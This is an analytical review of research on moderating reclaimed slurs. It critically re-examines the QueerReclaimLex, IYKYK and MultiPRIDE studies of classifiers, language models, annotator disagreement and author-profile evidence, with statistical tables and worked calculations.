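The instructions produced part of this gap. Nine of the eleven criteria for harm, including using a slur "in a pejorative way", applied only if the author was an outsider. A gay man who used the f-slur with contempt for another gay man could therefore be judged not harmful, although his use would be derogatory by the ordinary definition. The other two criteria, which covered frightening people and defending an oppressive system, applied to everyone.

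Annotators agreed more often when the author was an insider (83%, kappa 0.80) than when the author was an outsider (69.5%, kappa 0.60). Dorn and colleagues removed 88 cases where one annotator answered "harmful" and the other "not harmful", so the remaining test is somewhat less ambiguous than real moderation.

### Telling the models who is speaking

The researchers tested Perspective, Detoxify and three general language models: GPT-3.5, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, and Mistral 7B. Perspective and Detoxify can't take instructions, so the researchers gave them only the sentence. Both missed more than half of the posts that annotators considered harmful when written by outsiders, and flagged many harmless posts by insiders.

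The language models received one of three prompts. The basic prompt contained the definition of harm given to the annotators and an instruction to return a score between 0 and 1. The second added a statement such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post." The third also included four worked examples, each with an author, a post, a score and an explanation. In one, a trans person describes a customer who refused to pay because of who was serving her, and the explanation is that recounting such an incident isn't harmful.

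| Author and model | Basic prompt | Identity stated | Identity and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group, GPT-3.5 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| In-group, LLaMA 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| In-group, Mistral | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Out-group, GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Out-group, LLaMA 2 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Out-group, Mistral | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The table gives the F1 for harmful posts. Stating the author's identity helped GPT-3.5 with both insiders and outsiders. It helped LLaMA 2 only with outsiders, raising its recall from 0.54 to 0.80, and made Mistral worse with outsiders. Dorn and colleagues write in their discussion that F1 fell by an average of 19.8% when the author was identified as an insider, but their results don't show this.

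The worked examples made a bigger difference for insiders. LLaMA 2's precision roughly doubled, to 0.40. GPT-3.5 also flagged fewer insiders, but its recall for outsiders dropped from 0.80 to 0.53, so it seems to have flagged less from both groups. The researchers didn't test the examples without the identity statement, so some of the gain could come from the examples alone.

The table doesn't show that the models understood outsiders better than insiders. The basic prompt gave the models no way to tell the two apart, so they were answering the same question in both cases, and the researchers scored the answers against two different sets of labels. F1 also depends on how common harmful posts are. Given the overall shares of posts that annotators labeled harmful, a program that flagged every post would score about 0.27 for insiders and 0.90 for outsiders, and none of the models reached 0.90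 for outsiders.

An even simpler program could ignore the text and flag every outsider and no insiders. It would agree with the annotators roughly 83% of the time. The second prompt told the models whether the author was an insider and included a definition that explained why this mattered, but LLaMA 2 kept flagging insiders.

### Posts that give the author away

Some sentences make it obvious that the author is an insider. In one, the author writes that not all members of the group write code and that "some of us are actually really dumb". For 464 posts, both annotators thought the text implied an in-group author. Dorn and colleagues report that the models did worst on these posts, where F1 never exceeded 0.24 under any prompt, and conclude that the models couldn't use the clues.

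The F1 scores for these posts are misleading. Every published recall figure for them is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which implies that only 15 of the 464 were harmful. With so few, even a good classifier gets a low F1. One that caught 14 of the 15 and wrongly flagged just 5% of the rest would score only about 0.55.

The share of harmless posts that each model flagged is more informative, and we can estimate it from the published precision and recall.

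| Model | Basic prompt | Identity stated | Identity and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 35% | 15–23% |
| LLaMA 2 | 46% | 46% | 15% |
| Mistral | 27% | 11% | 5% |

(GPT-3.5 has a range in the last column because its published precision and F1 don't match.)

By this measure, stating the identity helped two of the three models considerably, and adding examples helped all of them. But Mistral also missed more harmful posts. It caught 11 of the 15 with the basic prompt, 6 with the identity and 5 with the examples. These counts are unreliable because one template can produce up to eight near-identical posts. The basic prompt still worked very badly for group members. With it, GPT-3.5 flagged more than half of the harmless posts in which the author had more or less said they belonged to the group.

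The models' scores also depended too much on which slur appeared. Each of the eight words went into the same templates, so scores based on how the author was using the word should have been similar for all of them. The choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels but, with the basic prompt, at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores. The models' percentages fell as the prompts gave more context.

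### How much of this is still true?

GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than the models available at the end of 2026, so the error rates above shouldn't be taken as current.

Newer models are clearly better at a related task, recognizing sentences that quote hate speech to denounce it. Perspective classified only 16% of *HateCheck*'s 173 such sentences correctly in 2020, while MiniMax classified 84% of what were presumably the same sentences correctly in 2026. Reclaimed slurs seem harder. Chance and colleagues, who sorted posts by a similar list of slur uses, reported in 2026 that moderation tools still largely failed to separate reclaimed uses from hateful ones.

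### From templates to real posts

Templates can isolate the effect of the author's identity more clearly than ordinary tweets can, because if a model's output changes when only the stated identity changes, that identity must be the cause. But the error rates from QueerReclaimLex probably don't match those on a real platform. The researchers chose tweets that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic, so the dataset leaves out reclaimed slurs that a classifier would have handled easily. This selection probably made the test harder for Perspective too, since Detoxify was trained on data released by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer.

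Swapping one slur for another can also make a sentence unrealistic. Someone wrote about wanting another queer coworker, but probably nobody wrote the same sentence with the t-word, and anyone who did might have meant something different. The annotators also had to judge slurs for groups they may not have belonged to. Four of the six described themselves, and all four identified with "queer" but only one with the t-word.

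The identity statement is also better evidence than a platform would have. Each prompt stated whether the author belonged to the group that the slur targets. A platform would have to guess this from something like the author's biography, where people can lie. The labels "in-group" and "out-group" also don't account for someone like a straight bartender whose gay customers trust him. The prompts also left out the thread and the author's history, which led Kurrek and colleagues to change 44 of 100 labels.

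Most of these simplifications make the task easier, so failing it is more informative than passing. A model that flags a harmless post after being told that the author belongs to the group the slur targets is unlikely to do better when it has to guess the author's identity. Similarly, *HateCheck* notes that a good result on its own test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness.

### Training on reclaimed examples

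Developers could also try to fix the classifier itself by training it on more reclaimed slurs. *Hate Speech Detection and Reclaimed Language* (Zsisku, Zubiaga and Dubossarsky, 2024) addresses false positives on reclaimed language and the compounded discrimination that results. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026), an entry in a contest on reclaimed slurs, recommends training that takes reclamation into account. It also describes the Reclaimed Hate Speech Dataset, which came out of Zsisku and colleagues' work, as essential for testing models in an in-group setting.

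The approach makes sense for a classifier that has rarely seen a slur labelled harmless. *HateCheck* expected its models to benefit from extra reclaimed examples too, but warned that new data can bring new biases. For instance, if most of the added examples say "I" or "us", the classifier may learn to treat first-person slurs as harmless even when they express self-hatred.

Finding enough examples of reclaimed slurs seems difficult, since there were only 553 among Kurrek and colleagues' 39,811 comments. Labelling them correctly also often requires knowing who wrote them. More training data could teach a text-only classifier that a slur next to "friendships" or "so important" is probably friendly, but it wouldn't help the classifier distinguish between identical posts like the two from the bar.

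## Community members who disagree about the same posts

Researchers often ask members of the group that a slur targets to decide which training examples contain a reclaimed use of it. If those members mostly agree, their labels can serve as the right answers. Chance and colleagues tested whether they do, using IYKYK (short for "if you know, you know"), a collection of 300 English posts. On most questions, the members agreed only slightly more than they would by chance.

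### Judging each post twice

IYKYK has 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), a later audit that reuses the posts, counts 146 from Twitter and 141 from DynaHate, a dataset of texts that people wrote largely to fool a hate speech classifier. Nearly half of the posts are therefore made-up examples, so there may be no fact about what their writers meant by the slur.

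Twenty-one people annotated the posts, with six to nine people per slur. Each chose a slur that their own community had reclaimed, then judged all 100 posts for that slur. They saw only the text of each post. The researchers gave them no training and asked them to answer from their own experience, not as representatives of a community.

Annotators said whether each use was derogatory, whom the slur was directed at, and whether the context was, for example, a quotation or sarcasm. They also labelled the use as pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither, assuming the author was in-group. Most importantly, they said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech if the author was in-group, and whether they would if the author was out-group. Because the same person judges the same words twice, a changed answer shows that the author's identity mattered to that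 person.

| Answer | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed, if the author is in-group | 49% | 36% | 73% |
| Derogatory | 57% | 68% | 46% |
| Report, if the author is in-group | 29% | 41% | 24% |
| Report, if the author is out-group | 56% | 56% | 54% |

These percentages are based on the published counts and exclude blank answers. Changing the imagined author from an insider to an outsider raised reporting by 30 percentage points for the n-word and 28 for the f-word, but only 16 for the b-word, which people of every gender already use in friendly ways.

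Annotators also called many uses derogatory that they wouldn't report if an insider had posted them. For the n-word, the first two rows add up to 119%, so in at least 19% of cases the same annotator called the same use both reclaimed and derogatory. Under the instructions, "derogatory" could include mock impoliteness, such as friends insulting each other for fun, so a use could be both. A classifier trained on the "derogatory" answers would learn to flag some posts that the annotators wanted left alone.

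### How much they agreed

| Krippendorff's alpha | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of reclamation | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Derogatory or not | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Target of the slur | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Main context | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Second context (optional) | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Report, if the author is in-group | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report, if the author is out-group | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

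No alpha value exceeds 0.33, and researchers usually want about 0.80. The type of reclamation was especially hard to agree on. All the annotators of a slur gave the same answer for only 3–7% of its posts, and that answer was almost always "neither". Treating pride and insular reclamation as one category barely improved agreement, and for the n-word it lowered alpha to −0.025. The annotators disagreed about whether the word was reclaimed at all, as well as about the kind of reclamation.

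We can convert alpha into the rate at which two randomly chosen annotators agree. They gave the same answer about reporting an n-word post roughly 70% of the time for an insider's post but only about 47% of the time for an outsider's, slightly less often than if they had flipped coins.

Alpha can be negative even when every annotator answers carefully and consistently. Suppose three of six annotators want every outsider's n-word post reported, and the other three want none of them reported. Nine of the 15 possible pairs of annotators (60%) then disagree about every post, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.60/0.50 = −0.20. A weaker version of this split could produce the actual −0.06.

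Some posts didn't suit the questions. In a few, the b-word meant "female dog" or "complain." One annotator wasn't comfortable judging b-word posts that also mentioned groups they didn't belong to. Annotators left 11.7% of the required answers blank for the b-word, compared with 0.6% for the n-word.

### What made annotators report a post

Chance and colleagues trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict whether an annotator would report a post, then counted how often the trees used each feature. The trees used the group of the post's author most often. They also often used whether the annotator found the use of the slur derogatory and whether the author had applied the slur to themselves.

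The researchers conclude that the author's identity mattered more for the f-word and b-word, while annotators of the n-word paid more attention to whether the use was derogatory. This is hard to reconcile with the annotators' answers, since changing the author's group raised reporting nearly twice as much for the n-word as for the b-word. Counting how often trees use a feature doesn't measure the size of its effect, because a tree may need many splits to capture a small, complicated effect and only one to capture a large, simple one.

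A second analysis examined when an annotator's decision depended on who the author was. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that an annotator gave different answers for an insider and an outsider.

| Feature | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pride reclamation, compared with neither | +42 | +17 | +12 |
| Insular reclamation, compared with neither | +19 | +12 | (+4) |
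| Quotation, compared with discussion of identity | (−9) | −14 | +56 |
| Discussion of the slur, compared with discussion of identity | −15 | (−10) | +23 |

(For the figures in parentheses, the 95% confidence interval includes zero.)

The most striking figure is for quotations of the n-word. Annotators reported outsiders far more often than insiders, so most of the changed answers presumably went in that direction. This would suggest that people who would let a Black author quote the word often wanted anyone else reported for the same quotation. That fits well with Anderson and Lepore's prohibitionism, which bans quotations too. But for the b-word, quotation made the author's identity matter less, so the annotators don't seem to apply one rule to all slurs.

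These estimates are uncertain. The paper's text describes them as not statistically significant because the dataset is small, but its table marks many of them as significant. Each column is based on answers from six to nine people, so one person with a firm rule about quotation could account for much of an effect.

### Perspective and the annotators

Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators' answers with Perspective's score for "identity attack". Their measure is the average total variation, or ATV:

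ATV = (1/*n*) × Σ |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

Here *n* is the number of posts, *hᵢ* is the share of annotators who would report post *i*, and *sᵢ* is its Perspective score. A lower ATV means the scores are closer to the annotators' answers. The researchers calculated it once for in-group authors and once for out-group authors, changing only *hᵢ*.

At most one of six annotators would report the post "this n-word DOUBLED DOWN????", spelled with "-a", if its author were in-group, and Perspective scored it at least 0.73. We can infer this from the published difference of −0.73 between the share of annotators who would report the post and Perspective's score. Because six people annotated the n-word posts, the share must be a multiple of 1/6. The score was 0.73 if nobody would report the post and 0.90 if one person would. Two people would imply a score of 1.06, which is above the maximum.

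Now suppose the score was 0.73 and four of the six would report the post if an outsider had written it. The difference would shrink to |0.67 − 0.73| = 0.06. Perspective would look almost perfectly accurate, although it had done the same thing.

| ATV, if the author is | N-word | F-word | B-word | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Out-group | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

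For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores are much closer to the ratings annotators would give if the writer weren't Black than to those they would give if the writer were. Perspective scored every such post at 0.40 or higher, so its error is at least 0.40 on each post that all the annotators would accept from a Black writer.

Scores for posts containing the f-word show no such pattern because Perspective made large mistakes in both directions. It gave at least 0.70 to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, which used the British slang word for them. It gave only about 0.07 to a retweet that sexualised muscular gay men, though every annotator would have reported it if an outsider had posted it.

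The ATV of 0.14 for outsiders' n-word posts is weak evidence that Perspective can tell those posts apart. If annotators split evenly on every post and a model scored every post 0.5, the ATV would be zero, even though the model couldn't distinguish between posts. Annotators were close to evenly split on outsiders' n-word posts. The comparison also treats Perspective's scores as probabilities, which Hartmann and colleagues warn against. But the gap between 0.42 and 0.14 can't come from Perspective's scores, because they are the same in both calculations.

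### Different rules or missing context?

Chance and colleagues interpret the low agreement as real disagreement within communities. Alternatively, annotators might mostly have agreed if they had known more about each post, and a small, unusual group of people might have made the disagreement look larger than it is.

Missing context clearly caused some of the disagreement. One post said that b-words "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who released the album *Lemonade*, while another thought it was nonsense, and they gave it opposite labels. Another post paraphrased lyrics by the rapper Noname, which only some readers would recognise. In an interview, one annotator said of lines that seemed to be about women of color but came with no context that "this could be nothing or hate speech". Kurrek and colleagues changed nearly half of the labels they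 rechecked against posters' histories, so more context might have changed many labels here too.

But telling annotators the author's group didn't help much. They agreed less on whether to report a post, when they were given the author's group, than on whether the slur was derogatory, when they were told to assume nothing about the author. These are different questions, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but the result is hard to explain if annotators disagreed mainly because they didn't know the author's group.

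Surveys about general rules avoid the problem of ambiguous posts. *Re-imagining Virtual Communities* (Chance and Chang, 2025) surveyed 12 Black social media users in their twenties. Five didn't use the n-word themselves, 11 thought other members of the group could, and 10 thought outsiders never should. They disagreed about who counts as a member. Some thought the word belonged to the whole African diaspora, while others thought it belonged only to Black people whose families had experienced racism in the United States.

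Twelve people are too few to represent a community, but disagreement also appears in larger surveys. Pew Research Center's *How Americans see the state of race relations* reports that Black women and older Black people are more likely than other Black people to say that a Black person should never use the n-word. The LGBT+ Italians whom Marra and colleagues surveyed disagreed about who could reclaim a slur and where. Of the 132, 19 also approved of reclaimed slurs in entertainment, art or literature.

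Chance and colleagues' seven interviews suggest a source of such differences. One trans interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word because they thought it belonged to gay men who aren't trans, so they considered it out-group language for themselves. This points to a weakness in the study's design. When the instructions said to suppose that the author was in-group, one annotator might have imagined any LGBTQ+ person and another only a gay man. Some of the disagreement about posts by in-group authors could therefore come from different ideas of who is in-group.

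The sample makes it hard to say how large the real differences are. The researchers recruited through three organisations for people who work in AI (Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML), and they don't claim that their results generalise. Of the 54 people who completed the screening survey, 21 finished the annotations. Six annotators form only 15 pairs, and each person is in five of them, so one unusual annotator affects a third of the comparisons.

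The interviewees may agree more than their communities do because they work in the same field and have similar educations. Or they may agree less, because these organisations are international. All three f-word interviewees compared the word with slurs in their native languages, and one said the English word sounded more "chic". An n-word interviewee had grown up in Nigeria, where people around them used other slurs, such as the f-word, more often. Disagreement between someone who grew up with a word and someone who learned about it later isn't quite the same as a dispute within the community that reclaimed it.

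Agreement also depends on the instructions people receive. Dorn and colleagues had annotators apply a list of criteria for harm, while Chance and colleagues asked people what they personally wanted. Dorn's annotators agreed with each other much more. The detailed criteria probably made them more consistent, but people can apply a rule consistently without agreeing that it is the right one.

Community members probably do disagree about the rules, though the IYKYK annotations probably make the disagreement look larger than it is. The surveys are better evidence that members disagree, because a missing thread or tone of voice can't explain why people answer a general question differently.

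### Is there one correct label?

If missing context explains a disagreement, the post may have a correct label that nobody can work out from the text. For example, whoever wrote the lemonade post either had Beyoncé in mind or didn't. In such cases, annotators should be able to answer "can't tell", and researchers should collect more context before choosing a label. For a platform, collecting more context could mean guessing authors' identities, which Chance and colleagues oppose because it supports surveillance.

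If people disagree about the rules, more context won't produce a correct label. Two gay men could know the author of the bar post well, agree that he was being affectionate, and still disagree about whether the f-word should be allowed on a public platform. Asking a thousand more gay men would show more precisely how many hold each view, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement.

Researchers usually settle disagreements among annotators by majority vote. Chance and colleagues compared that rule, under which a post counted as hate speech only if a majority would report it, with one under which a single objection was enough. For insiders' posts containing the n-word, the distance between Perspective's scores and the annotators' labels was 0.74 under the majority rule and 0.27 under the single-objection rule, so Perspective's scores for Black authors were closer to the labels that gave every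 annotator a veto. Whether one objection should be enough is a policy choice that can't be made from the annotations alone.

A majority vote also discards the views of annotators who were outvoted. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators labelled posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Disagreements between "hateful" and "offensive" made up 42.6% of the total, compared with the third expected if disagreements were spread evenly over the three pairs of labels. Where offensiveness becomes hate depends partly on each person's threshold. The paper tested three ways of recovering the outvoted views, including a model with a separate output for each annotator, and none worked.

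Perspectivism keeps the individual labels, though its weaker form, as *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) explains, may give some annotators more weight but still ends with a single label. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) treats every annotation of hate speech as a valid expression of the annotator's perspective. That goes too far for slurs, since an annotator who labels the post about smoking as homophobic because they don't know the British slang for cigarettes has made a mistake.

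*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* notes that the line between tasks with one right answer and tasks without one is poorly defined. A post containing a slur can raise both kinds of question. There is usually a right answer about how the author was using the word, even if it's hard to find out. Whether a platform should remove the post depends on the platform's rules, and members of the targeted group may reasonably want different rules.

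Disagreement within a community limits how many people any moderation decision can satisfy. If a share *h* of the community wants a post removed, removing it goes against 1 − *h* of them and leaving it up goes against *h*. When four of six people want it removed, even the best decision overrules two. Learning more about the author helps with identical posts, but it doesn't help here because everyone may already know who the author is.

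A platform could let users choose what they see instead of making one decision for everybody. Chance and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a participant objected to a simple on-off setting for the n-word because it would cause trouble for African Americans who use the word in a reclaimed way. They would have to turn the filter on and lose posts from their friends, or turn it off and see the racist posts too.

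## Author profiles as evidence: the MultiPRIDE contest

The IYKYK annotators only had to imagine that an author was in-group or out-group. A platform would need evidence of group membership, and the obvious source is the author's profile, where people often describe themselves briefly. MultiPRIDE, a 2026 contest, tested whether these biographies help classifiers recognise reclaimed slurs for LGBTQ+ people, and they mostly did not.

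### Three languages and two tasks

Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) organised the contest as part of an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology, and describe it in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*. Nineteen teams took part. In the first task, a classifier received only the text of a post and had to decide whether it used an LGBTQ+ term in a reclaimed way. In the second, it also received the author's biography.

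The dataset has 4,983 posts from 2020 to 2022: 1,811 in Italian, 1,461 in Spanish and 1,711 in English. The Italian and Spanish posts are tweets, most with the author's biography. The English posts come from the Reclaimed Hate Speech Dataset, which has no biographies, so the organisers left English out of the second task. Five native speakers labelled each post, and the organisers treated the majority label as correct. They tried to balance the annotators by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ+.

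| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of posts reclaimed | 19.1% | 15.1% | 8.6% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Macro-F1, always "not reclaimed" | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Macro-F1, organisers' baseline | 0.873 | 0.700 | 0.576 |
| Macro-F1, best text-only entry | 0.898 | 0.778 | 0.642 |
| Reclaimed test posts the best entry found | 110 of 139 | 52 of 88 | 22 of 59 |

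The third row shows what a program would score if it answered "not reclaimed" every time. In English that answer is right for 91.4% of posts, which gives an F1 of 0.955 for "not reclaimed" and 0 for "reclaimed", an average of 0.48. The best English entry's average was only 0.16 higher. It found 22 of the 59 reclaimed posts and wrongly labeled 45 others as reclaimed.

That entry came from the team Avahi, which prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial language model, with information about reclaimed terms. No other large language model won a ranking. Most teams fine-tuned much smaller models, so we can learn little from the contest about what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

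The English labels are also unreliable, as the alpha of 0.16 suggests. In one post labelled "reclaimed", the writer claims to use the t-word only when working on cars, and calls trans people and drag queens "too fabulous" to abbreviate. The post is friendly, but the writer is declining to call anyone by the slur. *SaFe Tweets at MultiPRIDE* (Visconti and Manzi, 2026) compares two English posts that complain about other people saying the f-word, one labelled "reclaimed" and the other "not reclaimed".

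The label "not reclaimed" covers every other kind of post, including neutral and supportive ones, so it doesn't mean derogatory either. Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza (2026), in *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE*, give the example of an Italian tweet pointing out that trans people are human beings, not an ideology. A platform therefore couldn't simply delete whatever a MultiPRIDE classifier labels "not reclaimed". A high score in the contest also doesn't prove that a classifier can tell reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones, because the classifier might be good mainly at recognising posts that contain no slur.

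### Why Italian was easier

Many of the Italian posts can be labelled correctly from a single word. Ferrando and colleagues counted how often each term appeared in reclaimed posts and in other posts in the test set.

| Term | Reclaimed posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Italian "forci" | 25 | 0 |
| Italian "frocia", "frocie" | 12 | 3 |
| Italian "frocio", "froci" | 43 | 105 |
| Italian "trans" | 5 | 451 |
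| English f-word, long form | 48 | 422 |

"Frocio" is roughly the Italian equivalent of the f-slur, and "forci" is its plural with two letters swapped. Every test post with the swapped spelling used the slur in a reclaimed way, perhaps because someone insulting gay men has no reason to write it like that. The feminine "frocia" is nearly as strong a sign of reclamation. Crescenzi and colleagues cite earlier research that found this form emerged among people who had already reclaimed the word.

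"Trans" isn't a slur, but it appears in 456 of the 725 Italian test posts (63%), and only 5 of those are reclaimed. A program that answered "not reclaimed" whenever it found "trans" would therefore get all but 5 of those posts right. The other 269 posts split almost evenly, 134 reclaimed and 135 not. The winning entry made 44 mistakes on the whole test. Even if all 44 were among those 269 posts, it got at least 84% of the 269 right, so it had learned a good deal more than the rule about "trans". It had presumably also learned spellings such as "forci".

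Crescenzi and colleagues came second in Italian, with 0.896, using a method that ignores sentence structure. They counted words, pairs of words and short strings of letters in each tweet, giving more weight to the rarer ones. A logistic regression then added up a learned score for each item. The letter strings help it recognise different forms of the same slur. The team also prompted two small general language models on a separate set of 218 tweets. These scored 0.17 and 0.43, and the smaller model labelled 216 of the tweets as reclaimed.

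Word-count classifiers did worse in the other languages. Ciminelli, Corvino and colleagues, in *The Hate Busters at MultiPRIDE*, entered one alongside a fine-tuned language model, XLM-RoBERTa. In Spanish, the language model won the text-only task with 0.778, and the word-count classifier scored 0.710. In English, the word-count classifier scored 0.529, not far above the 0.48 for always answering "not reclaimed". About 10% of the English test posts with the long form of the f-word are reclaimed, close to the rate for all English posts, so the word's presence barely helps a classifier pick out reclaimed posts.

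The way the organisers selected posts probably made the shortcuts stronger. They first searched for slurs and other LGBTQ+ terms. Then, to find more reclaimed uses, which are rare, they kept only posts that also contained a word such as "pride", "rainbow", "rights" or "phobia". This second step also favours openly friendly posts, and the words "rights" and "phobia" bring in political discussions of trans people, which are easy to label "not reclaimed". Ferrando and colleagues warn that classifiers may rely on these surface clues instead of recognising what the author intended.

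"Nothing but f-words in this bar tonight" would pass the first step but fail the second, because it doesn't mention pride or anything like it. Jokes between friends often don't mention such things either. The contest therefore leaves out many of the posts with reclaimed slurs that would be hardest for a text-only classifier to classify, and for which the author's biography could be most useful.

### Biographies mostly lowered the scores

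Ferrando and colleagues expected biographies to help, since whether a slur is reclaimed depends so much on who is writing. They published 24 pairs of scores, with and without biographies, including two pairs for their own baseline. The score with biographies was lower in 15 of the 24. The largest gain was 0.034 and the largest loss was 0.155. In Italian, the best entry with biographies scored 0.902, slightly above the best text-only entry. In Spanish, the best such entry scored 0.738, well below the text-only winner's 0.778.

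Some of these pairs aren't fair comparisons because the team also changed its model. Damo and Ocampo (2026, *HateItOff at MultiPRIDE*), for instance, entered different models in the two tasks. But in their own tests, adding biographies made no difference in Italian and lowered the scores in Spanish. Visconti and Manzi used the same system for both Italian tasks. It found 103 of the 139 reclaimed posts from the text alone and only 75 with biographies added.

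Several teams blamed their losses on irrelevant text in the biographies. Crescenzi and colleagues found hashtags, quotations and political statements that had nothing to do with reclamation. Le Pollotec, Apostol and Truică (2026), in *NetGuardAI at MultiPRIDE*, had the largest loss and give "Music lover" and "Madrid" as examples. With biographies, their Spanish classifier found only 3 of the 88 reclaimed posts, down from 64, and labeled all but four posts in the test "not reclaimed". Irrelevant words alone could hardly cause that, and it looks more as if the training failed.

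Another team, Kenji-Endo, trained its own small language model on text without emojis. Ferrando and colleagues report that 34.3% of the biographies contained at least one character that the model had to break into raw bytes, compared with 9.9% of the tweets. The model may therefore have had trouble with the rainbow flag emoji, the clearest marker that many people put in their profiles.

Most teams pasted the biography after the tweet. The Italian training set has only 207 reclaimed posts, so a model has few examples from which to learn that a flag or the word "lesbian" in a biography matters and "Madrid" doesn't. Many biographies also contain nothing useful. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) quotes a reclaimed Spanish tweet in which a man says he woke up more of a "marica", a slur for gay men, than on any other day. In his biography, he says he's an architect from Popayán,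 Colombia. About 8% of the Italian training posts and 6% of the Spanish ones have no biography.

Most of the gains and losses are also too small to mean much. When Tedeschini and Fasulo trained the same Italian classifier five times with different random starting points, its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.03. When Crescenzi and colleagues ran two tests on their training data, biographies raised the average score in one and lowered it in the other. The contest shows that adding biographies in simple ways is unlikely to help, but it doesn't really show that they are harmful.

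The labels may be part of the problem too. Ferrando and colleagues write that biographies can help annotators, but they don't make clear whether their annotators saw any. If the annotators saw only the text, they had to guess who was speaking, and a classifier that used a biography to correct a wrong guess would lose points for it.

### Guessing who belongs to the community

Tedeschini and Fasulo, who entered the contest as AIWizards, tried to infer the user's identity in a separate step. They used DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, to predict from each training tweet and the user's biography whether the user was part of the LGBT community. The prediction was yes for 39.6% of the Italian posts and 41.3% of the Spanish ones.

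They then trained one small model to predict DeepSeek's answers and another to recognise reclaimed slurs. Both models received the tweet and the biography. Each turned a post into a list of numbers, and a gate combined the two lists:

combined = *g* × text model + (1 − *g*) × user model

Here *g* is a list of weights between 0 and 1 that the system calculates for each post. Where a weight is close to 1, the system relies mostly on the model trained on slurs, and where it is close to 0, mostly on the model trained on identity. The influence of a biography can therefore vary widely from post to post.

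The system did no better than a single model given the same text. In the team's own tests, it scored 0.88 in Italian, against 0.90 for the single model, and 0.64 in Spanish, against 0.67. Neither difference was statistically significant.

One likely reason is that belonging to the community is fairly weak evidence that a post is reclaimed. DeepSeek attributed 430 of the Italian training posts to community members, but only 207 of all the training posts were reclaimed. Even if members had written all of those, more than half of their posts would be something else, such as news, arguments about rights or complaints about slurs. Visconti and Manzi's classifier called one tweet reclaimed although its author, who is proud to be gay, was listing the slurs that would offend him.

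DeepSeek's guesses may also have added little new information. DeepSeek was given the tweet as well as the biography, so a friendly use of a slur would itself suggest that the author was gay, and the second model could already learn from the same words. Tedeschini and Fasulo tried giving the identity model only the biography, but it performed worse. They also had no record of how the users actually identified, so they couldn't check how often DeepSeek was right.

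One of the system's serious mistakes was labelling a tweet as reclaimed when it expressed hope that the coronavirus would clean up among gay people and lesbians. Tedeschini and Fasulo suggest that clues about the user may have outweighed the words of the tweet, though they couldn't confirm this. The training data may also have contained too few hostile examples of certain slurs.

### What a profile marker is worth

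A marker such as a rainbow flag can be good evidence and still not change a classifier's decision. Suppose that 9% of posts are reclaimed, about the English rate in MultiPRIDE. Suppose also that the marker appears in the profiles behind 60% of the reclaimed posts and 10% of the rest. (Those two figures are invented.)

Out of 1,000 posts, 90 are reclaimed, and 54 of them come with the marker. Of the other 910 posts, 91 come with it. That makes 145 posts with the marker, of which 54 are reclaimed. Bayes' theorem puts the same calculation in terms of probabilities:

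P(reclaimed, given the marker) = (0.09 × 0.60) / (0.09 × 0.60 + 0.91 × 0.10) = 0.054 / 0.145 ≈ 0.37

The marker raises the probability of reclaimed use from 9% to about 37%, so the post is still more likely not to be reclaimed. A classifier that chooses the likelier answer will label posts "not reclaimed" with or without the marker, and will make the same 90 mistakes per 1,000 posts. This may be another reason why biographies improved the scores so little in MultiPRIDE.

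The marker can change the decision when the text makes a reclaimed use plausible. It is six times as common with reclaimed posts as with others, so it multiplies the odds of reclaimed use by six. If the chance is 30% based on the text alone, the marker raises the odds from 3 to 7 to 18 to 7, or 72%. If the text is so hostile that the chance is only 1%, the marker raises it to about 6%, and the post should still count as hostile. These calculations treat the text and the marker as independent evidence, but people with flags in their profiles probably also write about Pride more often, so the real effect would usually be smaller.

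An operator can also weigh how bad each mistake would be, rather than choose the likelier answer. If every post that isn't reclaimed is derogatory, leaving up a post with a 9% chance of being reclaimed is better only if the operator considers a wrongful deletion more than about ten times as bad as a missed insult (91/9). At 37%, the threshold falls to about 1.7 times (63/37). The operator could also send posts with the marker to a human moderator.

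But the same arithmetic puts people without the marker at a disadvantage. In the example, 36 reclaimed posts and 819 others come without it, so its absence lowers the probability that a post is reclaimed from 9% to 4%. If a gay man keeps his sexuality out of his profile, this classifier would be more likely to treat his reclaimed slur as derogatory than if it had ignored profiles.

### Should platforms infer who is gay?

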